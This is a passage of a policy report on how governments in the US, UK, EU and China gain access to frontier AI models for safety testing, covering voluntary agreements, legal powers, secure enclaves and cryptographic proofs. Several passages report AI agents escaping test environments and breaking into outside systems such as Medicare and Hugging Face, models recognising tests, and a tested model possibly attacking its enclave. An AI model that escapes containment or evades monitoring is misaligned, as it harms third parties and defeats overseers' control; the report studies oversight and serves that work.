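This pressure partly answers the complaint that developers can leave voluntary testing at any time. But if officials delay a model or remove a company from a partner list, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was based on a test result, a hunch or a grudge.

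### An examiner that also wants the models

On 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was talking to developers to gain "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not name the companies, confirm that any had given the NSA a model before its release, or make clear whether the testing programme had started.

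At the same event, Kosiba discussed both testing and the NSA's own use of AI. The agency wants to acquire the technology faster, and he promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that its use complied with the law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also directed national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to their staff. The same talks with a developer could therefore cover both a 30-day examination of a model and its long-term supply.

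This is the conflict between examiner and user described in the previous section, and the order does little to limit it. The order requires protections against leaks, insider threats and intellectual property theft, and states that access should be subject to "use" requirements. It does not define those requirements or specify what happens to the access after 30 days, though the framework may.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the concentration of power in the NSA's director, who helps set the threshold and then decides which models pass it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, assess the standards. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish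 the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The centres have secure buildings and relevant staff, and they are independent of the developers because they receive no income from them. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA's director also answers to. They would be better at catching a badly designed test than at resisting the department if it wanted a particular result. Publishing the partner criteria is the easier half of the proposal, since a hospital or a bank can learn why it qualifies without learning anything about the benchmark.

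### The British institute

UK AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart and depends similarly on goodwill. Microsoft signed an agreement with the institute that the company described as similar to its American one. The institute's staff have also tested Anthropic's models, including Fable 5's filters, but they got no more than about a quarter of AL1's 20 business days for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A larger staff can run more tests at once in a short window, but it can do little to speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as finding a suspicious result, designing a new test for it and repeating the test.

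In 2025 the British and American bodies tested products from OpenAI and Anthropic and reported weaknesses to the companies. By the companies' accounts, some were security flaws in the software around an agent, and others were ways of getting past the safeguards against dangerous requests. The companies repaired or redesigned parts of their systems as a result. This is the best evidence that voluntary testing can make a deployed system safer. The tests covered filters and agent software as well as the model, and testers with only a copy of the weights would have found few of those faults.

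Private reporting suited this work because an examiner who finds a way past a filter can give the developer the exact prompts, and the developer can fix the flaw before anyone else learns of it. Outsiders then have to trust the developer's claim that the fix works, unless the examiner retests it and publishes the result.

The institute ran tests with live internet access in July 2026, and in September it tested GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. Live access lets examiners watch an agent deal with real websites, which a model is less likely to recognise as part of a test, but it also puts those websites at risk from the agent. The Medicare breach happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation with the same kind of access, so an institute that tests this way needs to monitor its own runs as closely as it would want a developer to.

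Britain has an additional weakness because most of the companies it relies on are American. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and nobody outside the process knows the answer. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and the British government did not respond to its questions. The June ban on foreign users of Fable 5 shows that the US government is willing to cut off access by nationality. If it did the same for unreleased models, UK AISI could be unable to test American models before their release, even with all its agreements still in place.

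### What the governments gain by asking

A voluntary agreement can take effect as soon as both sides sign it. The American centre tested models for almost two years without any new law from Congress, and NIST says it drafted the latest agreements so that they could adapt quickly as AI advances. Bills that would require testing were still proposals in July. Developers might release newer generations of hacking agents before a law could specify how to test the current ones.

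The governments also contribute classified information that the companies lack. The NSA can build a test around records of how foreign intelligence services break into power grids, which a developer cannot lawfully see even if it hires excellent hackers. Cooperation may also make developers more forthcoming, because a company that expects to fix problems rather than pay fines has less reason to withhold the version of its model without safeguards. However, nobody has compared what developers supply voluntarily with what they would supply under a legal order.

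There is a good case for keeping the hacking benchmark secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes the usual argument that detailed offensive tests would give attackers a guide for assessing and improving their own systems. Secrecy also protects the test, because questions that never appear in public are less likely to end up in training data, and a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily tune a model to land just below it.

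This reasoning doesn't apply to every dangerous subject or every document. In October the software company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the US testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a tool to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. If the centre can support a public test in that field, the government should at least explain why seven pages of procedure on hacking must stay secret.

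### What they can't require or show

The scheme covers only developers that take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major companies decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the danger. A company can also take part but limit what examiners learn, by supplying a version of its model with the safeguards intact or by answering questions about training data slowly. Examiners with no power to demand more can record the shortfall or leave, but leaving would end the access they have.

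Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for the government to access. The order requires access before a model is released to trusted partners, so it sets no deadline for a developer that plans no such release. The centre's agreements allow evaluations of unreleased models, but those tests alone would not have revealed the Medicare breach. When the companies took their final look at the framework, they found no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before release, according to the September Axios report.

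Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN in May that the testing centre lacked the staff and computing power that large companies have for rigorous tests, though she thought the new partnerships might help. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, led the centre when it announced the May agreements, but resigned after a few months. Reuters relayed a claim that, as early as the spring, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. The centre has a part in the new framework, but the White House cited trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department as a reason to bring the centre's leaders closer.

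Some people see an advantage in that because, as the Associated Press noted, proximity to the president could bring the centre money and attention. Others worry that officials will soften findings that embarrass an important industry. Readers could look for signs of this by comparing the centre's published results with those of UK AISI or a private evaluator on the same model, but the centre has stopped publishing reports. By August, members of Congress were asking why.

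As a result, even the favourable claims about voluntary testing are hard to check. Outsiders can't calculate how often the centre's tests find a serious fault, because the number of faults is secret and there is no public list of the 40 evaluations. They also can't compare the models that the NSA designated with those it passed over. If a covered model has a serious fault, outsiders can't tell whether the examiners missed it, found it but the developer ignored it, or never had the right version of the model. Investigators may discover which of these happened if the model later causes a disaster.

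A government could publish much of the information about its tests without helping an attacker. It could disclose the name and version of each model after release, how many days the testers had, whether they could fine-tune the model and turn off its filters, and whether the developer fixed the flaws they found. It could withhold the tasks, the scores near the threshold and any unfixed flaws. The voluntary agreements don't prevent a developer from consenting to this disclosure, and a company proud of its cooperation would have little reason to refuse.

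## Laws that let authorities demand access

A developer can legally turn down a voluntary testing agreement, but in the European Union, one that refuses a formal demand for access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. China requires developers to file documents and pass tests before they offer most generative AI services to the public. The United States has no federal law requiring developers to submit models for testing, though a Senate bill would create one. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, is using older powers to demand documents.

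### The EU's main powers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand information about models and access to them, and Article 101 sets the fines.

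| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91: information | To check whether a developer complies with the Act, or when the Act's scientific panel makes a well-founded request | The documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance |
| Article 92: evaluation | When that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU | Access to the model through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" |
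| Article 101: fines | When a developer breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading answers or withholds access, intentionally or through negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The ceiling is €15 million for a developer with annual sales of €200 million, because 3% of its sales would be only €6 million. For a developer with sales of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million.

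Article 91 is more useful than Article 92 for finding out how people use a deployed system, because Article 92 is about examining the model. Article 91's "any other information" could include how often a filter fires or what a developer's monitoring has found, as long as the Commission needs it to check compliance.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the procedure. Before fining a developer, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

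### Whether the EU can demand weights

Article 92 of the EU AI Act names source code but not weights. Source code is the program that trains or runs a model, so a developer could hand it all over and still withhold the weights. The article's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad enough to cover weights, but a developer could argue that legislators would have named weights if they had meant to include them, since the Act mentions them in its exemption for open-source models.

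Under the July regulation, access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. That would presumably include fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards, where staff can use them.

An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot extend it, so a developer fighting a demand for weights could still argue in court that the Commission had gone beyond Article 92. The Commission would reply that weights are one of the "technical means" the article already covers.

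The Commission seems to have a stronger case for demanding access to weights on the developer's servers than for demanding a copy. The regulation requires access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and a controlled interface is enough for nearly every useful test. A demand for a copy would be easier to defend if the developer had failed to provide a working interface.

Some of the regulation's less noticed provisions may matter more to examiners than its mention of weights. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the access, so a developer can't obstruct a test with low request limits. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the examiners' work. That keeps the test questions secret, but it leaves the developer relying on the Commission's security to prevent anyone from reconstructing part of the model.

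### Who would see the model

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, and the developer can object if it thinks they lack independence. When choosing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment.

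The rule is sensible, but it may make the Commission choose between experienced evaluators and ones who are independent of the industry. Few people have experience testing the most advanced models, and many of them gained it by working with the developers, as METR did on Mythos 5.1. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such evaluators.

The Commission must protect business secrets, but if it brings a case against a developer, a few of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, under strict terms. The file could contain documents from rival companies. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the developer's need to see it.

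### The Code of Practice and its 20 days

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched in good time and failed to find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators should get access, information and time that suit the risk and the method of testing. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. After release, signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the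 version with the fewest safeguards, if these exist.

The 20 days are a guideline, so a developer that allows less does not automatically break the Code. Because the Code says "appropriate", the developer also makes the first decision about access. When UK AISI and Apollo Research had about a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Commission could not yet fine anyone for allowing so little time. It can now ask a developer to justify such a short period, and its first requests for information covered the use of outside evaluators.

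### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents developers that deal with the AI Office, and 29 August was a Saturday.

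One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients.

The requests' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a recipient, because the Act lets companies ignore a "simple" request for some AI systems built on models. But according to Mondaq, requests to developers of general-purpose models are legally binding, and under Article 91 the developer "shall supply" the information.

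In the autumn the Commission turned to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got out of their test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the Commission contacted both companies about the incidents in October. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission sent them specific questions on 6 November, so there may have been two rounds of contact.

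The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe and which models were responsible. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give her officials an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press.

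Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the agents were running on unreleased models. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which somewhat supports the official's reading, but that phrase suggests a planned trial, and nobody planned for the agents to attack Hugging Face.

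The Act gives the Commission much more power over products than over models that a company keeps to itself. If the developers are right, the Commission could demand little about the internal runs in which an incident like the Medicare breach occurs, and even if the Commission is right, its power begins only after something has gone wrong.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, it had not yet demanded access to either company's models.

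### China's tests before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to most public chatbots. The provider's submission includes a report on its own safety tests, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

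A 2024 technical standard set out how providers should run the tests, and a national standard built on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the provider had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for testing, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, and could refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

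These tests catch frequent failures, but a model that gave an unacceptable answer 5% of the time would fail about 50 of 1,000 questions and still pass, because the limit was 100. Much of the standard concerns political content, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and far less of it covers whether a model could help someone break into a server.

Officials also examine the models themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were asking models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba large batches of questions. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a team of officials came to its office and worked in a conference room. The company failed the first time and needed months to pass. By the end of 2024, the regulator had approved 302 services. It publishes their names but not their test results.

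Under China's rules, a provider under inspection must explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithm works, and give "necessary" technical and data support. The rules don't say that a provider must hand over weights, but an official could read "necessary" support as covering them, and a company in China would be in a poor position to object. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Penalties come mainly from China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, and regulators can also order a provider to suspend its service.

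The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. China examines more before release than the EU does, but its rules have the same gap for internal systems.

### What the United States once required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on their weights but not to hand them over. It applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These companies had to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them from theft, and how the model had performed in safety tests.

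The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. The Act generally keeps this information confidential. Anyone who deliberately refuses to supply it faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, though the prison term might concern its executives.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring AI companies to report every quarter. On 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The reports would have helped officials judge little beyond how easily someone could steal a model. They would not have let the government test a model or see how people used it.

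### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each developer would have to take part and, on request, supply the materials "necessary to carry out the program", which "may include" the source code, training data and model weights.

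Under the bill, a developer would have to deliver its weights only if the energy secretary asked for them and the programme needed them. The bill doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, or whether access through an interface would be enough. Records of use aren't on the bill's list, but the list is open-ended.

A developer that failed to comply could not release its system, and publishing the weights would count as a release. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start training a system for commercial use, so the obligation could begin before training does.

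The bill is much weaker on confidentiality. It calls for classified testing and, where feasible, assessments by independent third parties, but it doesn't say which officials or contractors could handle the weights or when they must delete them. An existing law punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets, but that law doesn't require a laboratory to protect weights against a foreign intelligence service.

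The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were still pressing for a vote a year later. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November elections. The Democrats then won both chambers, but the new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one, and Trump could veto it.

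Other senators have discussed a milder law. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they take reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release. That would give developers a way to contest a decision, which they lack under Executive Order 14409. The law would probably also override some state laws on AI.

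### The FTC's demands for documents

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, so it didn't need a new law to begin investigating AI companies. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

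Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and can require documents, written answers and testimony. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency also planned to send demands to other organisations, which might hold records the two companies lack.

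In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to describe their investments and partnerships within 45 days. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

If a company ignores a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, so the company doesn't face an immediate fine. The company can argue in court that the demand is too broad or irrelevant. The FTC must generally keep the material it receives confidential, but can share it with Congress and other law enforcement agencies.

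The FTC's demands can cover electronic files, which in principle include weights. But the FTC would have to explain why it needed the weights to decide whether a company had misled or harmed consumers. Internal emails, incident records and logs are more relevant to that question. This old consumer protection power may be more useful for learning what a deployed system did than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's explicit mention of weights.

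### Whether the authorities can use their powers

Chips are a smaller obstacle to testing than they might seem. Full fine-tuning of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model described earlier would require 168 chips. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them around the clock for 28 days (20 business days) would cost an authority about $340,000. The Commission could avoid most of that cost by having the developer provide the capacity, as the July regulation allows.

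Secure facilities are harder to obtain. The Commission is building its own protected test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. Until these are ready, the Commission could not safely store a copy of the weights if it demanded one.

Staffing may be the tightest limit. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser. The panel is an advisory body. It can warn the AI Office about a risk, and its members can serve as evaluators, but someone still has to design and run the tests. Suppose six people each spend 40 working days on a model, half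 of them on preparation and analysis. Evaluating twelve models a year would take 2,880 working days, the full-time work of about 13 people.

Written answers are easier to demand but hard to check. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

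The American bill would give the job of examining models to a department that already has secure laboratories, powerful computers and experts in nuclear weapons. But the bill provides no money and allows only 90 days to set up the programme. The department also uses advanced models for its own weapons research, so it would have the same conflict of interest as the NSA, as both an examiner and a user of models.

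Penalties can't make a company disclose something it doesn't know. If the Commission had asked OpenAI in early July whether its agents had broken into any government websites, the company could have truthfully said that it knew of none, because it had not yet searched the records of the Medicare run. Virkkunen said in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. An authority can require a developer to search its records, but the authority would have to specify what to look for, because there are tens of petabytes to go through.

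## Secure computing and checks on which model is being served

An examiner can use a secure enclave to test a model without receiving it and without showing the developer the test questions. This reduces how much they have to trust each other. Without an enclave, an examiner working on a developer's servers has to trust the developer not to keep the questions, and a developer that hands over its weights has to trust the examiner's security.

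Examiners also need to know whether the model they tested is the one the public uses. An enclave can provide evidence of this, but only if the developer also runs its public service in enclaves. Otherwise, outsiders have to compare the service's answers with those of a model they trust, and they can miss small or occasional changes.

### Inside a secure enclave

Evaluators have good reason to keep their test questions secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but they might still do so by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's secrets in particular.

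An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts all the enclave's memory with it, so a technician at the cloud company who read the memory directly would find only scrambled data.

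The signed statement, or attestation, contains a hash of each layer of software in the enclave. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different number. A test then goes as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the model and score its answers, and on what may leave the enclave.
2. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
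3. Each party requests an attestation that includes a random number of its own choosing, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new. It checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the agreed software.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted tests. Only this enclave has the keys to decrypt them.
5. The enclave decrypts both and runs the tests.
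6. The agreed result leaves the enclave, which then shuts down and destroys its temporary key.

A matching hash means little if nobody knows what the software does. Ideally, both parties can read the source code and rebuild the program themselves to confirm that they get the same hash. That is difficult when the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code, while a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, and none that could send data out.

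### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this kind of work, ran a small trial in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret tests. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

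Human approval therefore took much longer than the computation. If an evaluator revised its program 50 times during a study and each approval took the same 26 minutes or so, the approvals alone would take about 22 hours. This process suits a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended search, in which evaluators use each result to choose the next test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect either party's real secrets.

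Google DeepMind and its partners have since done so, as Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). They put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, into an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about harmful content. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

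The trial still required AVERI to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. Google's services also verified the attestation. AVERI could not inspect all of Gemini's code because some of it was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace, a limitation AVERI accepted. Outsiders also can't independently rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps.

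The trial shows that a large developer will put private weights in an enclave with someone else's secret tests. It is weaker evidence that an evaluator doesn't need to trust the developer. The next trial would be more convincing if it used a different cloud company and an independent verifier. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

### What enclaves cost

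The early prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It ran three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Generating 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours in the enclave, and about 8 minutes with no enclave on a GPU, the kind of specialised chip that runs most large models. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but the paper's prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a ratio of 48. The 21.7 figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave.

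Newer GPUs can run enclaves themselves, which removes most of the penalty. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a small model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the platform that the test used.

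| Source | Model, hardware and use | Without enclave | With enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Compressed Llama 3.1 8B on four processor cores | $2.61 per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B on one GPU, one request at a time | 117 tokens a second | 99 tokens a second |
| Cai and colleagues | The same, 64 requests at once | 971 tokens a second | 943 tokens a second |
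| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1 on eight GPUs, ordinary use | Baseline | 6.7% more time |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | The same, while copying out activations | Baseline | 33.4% more time |

Copying out activations takes longer because of how the processor controls the GPU. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and replays them with a single command. To read the activations, it has to send the instructions separately, and the enclave encrypts the traffic each time. But most of the delay occurs even without encryption. In one set of measurements, reading activations raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds without an enclave, and adding the enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds.

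An evaluator can therefore study a large model's internals in an enclave with tolerable overhead. Pour Demain's design covers activations and gradients but not fine-tuning, which was the most effective technique in the earlier experiments. Model size is also a limit. The Gemini trial used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the 1.05-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need at least 14 such GPUs just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work.

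### Weak points in the hardware and software

Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of enclaves. In a side-channel attack, an intruder works out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. Other attacks interfere with the chip while it is running, or make it treat two memory addresses as the same location. Once a flaw is known, the manufacturer can issue a fix and users can reject attestations from unpatched machines, but neither step recovers weights that have already leaked.

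Users also have to trust the manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software in the chip are secret and only the manufacturer can vouch for them. Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers makes the result harder to fake but increases the chance that the weights will leak. Suppose each of two manufacturers' enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break both to fake both results, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.25%, but could steal the weights by breaking either one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

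Mistakes in the surrounding software may be a more common problem than broken chips. Meta uses enclaves built on AMD and Nvidia chips so that AI features can summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited this system and found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

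A model being tested for hacking ability might attack the enclave from inside. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But the chip computes the hash as the software loads, so a later change might not affect it. Trask and colleagues note the same problem with administrators, who could change the code after the attestation if the enclave let them log in.

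### Proofs that don't depend on a chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. A developer would first publish a commitment, a short number that ties it to specific weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the developer would compute a proof that the committed weights, run on a given prompt, produce that answer. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting Intel, AMD or Nvidia. By combining proofs for many answers, a developer could also prove a property of the model, such as its score on a public test.

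This would solve the problem of substitution but not that of secret questions, because the developer needs the prompts to compute the proofs.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof, which has to cover the model's very large number of arithmetic operations. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for just 16 tokens of text took about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, using a different method and different hardware, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and that checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. At 388 seconds each, proofs for the answers to a 1,000-question test would take about four and a half days, unless several machines shared the work.

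Larger models take longer, though perhaps not in proportion to their size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, the time for a 512-token text rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as the models grew about a hundredfold, to 13 billion parameters. The 1.05-trillion-parameter model would need about 16 minutes for each text if that trend continued, or almost three hours if the time grew in proportion to size beyond 13 billion parameters. Either would be far too slow for a service that has to answer a billion requests a day within seconds.

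Spot checks would be more practical. The developer could commit to all of a day's answers, and an auditor could then choose 100 at random and ask for proofs. At 16 minutes each, the proofs would take about 27 hours of machine time. If the developer had used a different model for 5% of the answers, the auditor would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one. These estimates assume that the trend holds and that the developer can't predict which answers the auditor will choose.

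Researchers are also looking for faster proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can work at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much faster check, in which the developer reveals the values along one path through the network. The auditor can verify the path in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof discloses some of the weights, so an auditor who collected enough proofs could assemble more of the model.

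### Linking the tested model to the public one

Schnabl and colleagues extend attestation from the audit to the public service. After an enclave runs the audit, it publishes a signed record linking the model's hash to the audit result. The public service also runs in an enclave, which will not load weights with a different hash. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the model, the audit result and the prompt. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator that an audited model produced it.

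Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, a practice called quantisation, and the method has to allow for this. An enclave can attest that it made the compressed version from the original, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though other differences in the set-up also contributed to the gap.

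Cai and colleagues' enclave reduced throughput by less than 3% when handling 64 requests at once, so performance is no longer a strong reason for a developer to refuse. But the developer would have to adapt its service and let outsiders verify enough of its software to make the hashes meaningful.

### Comparing answers statistically

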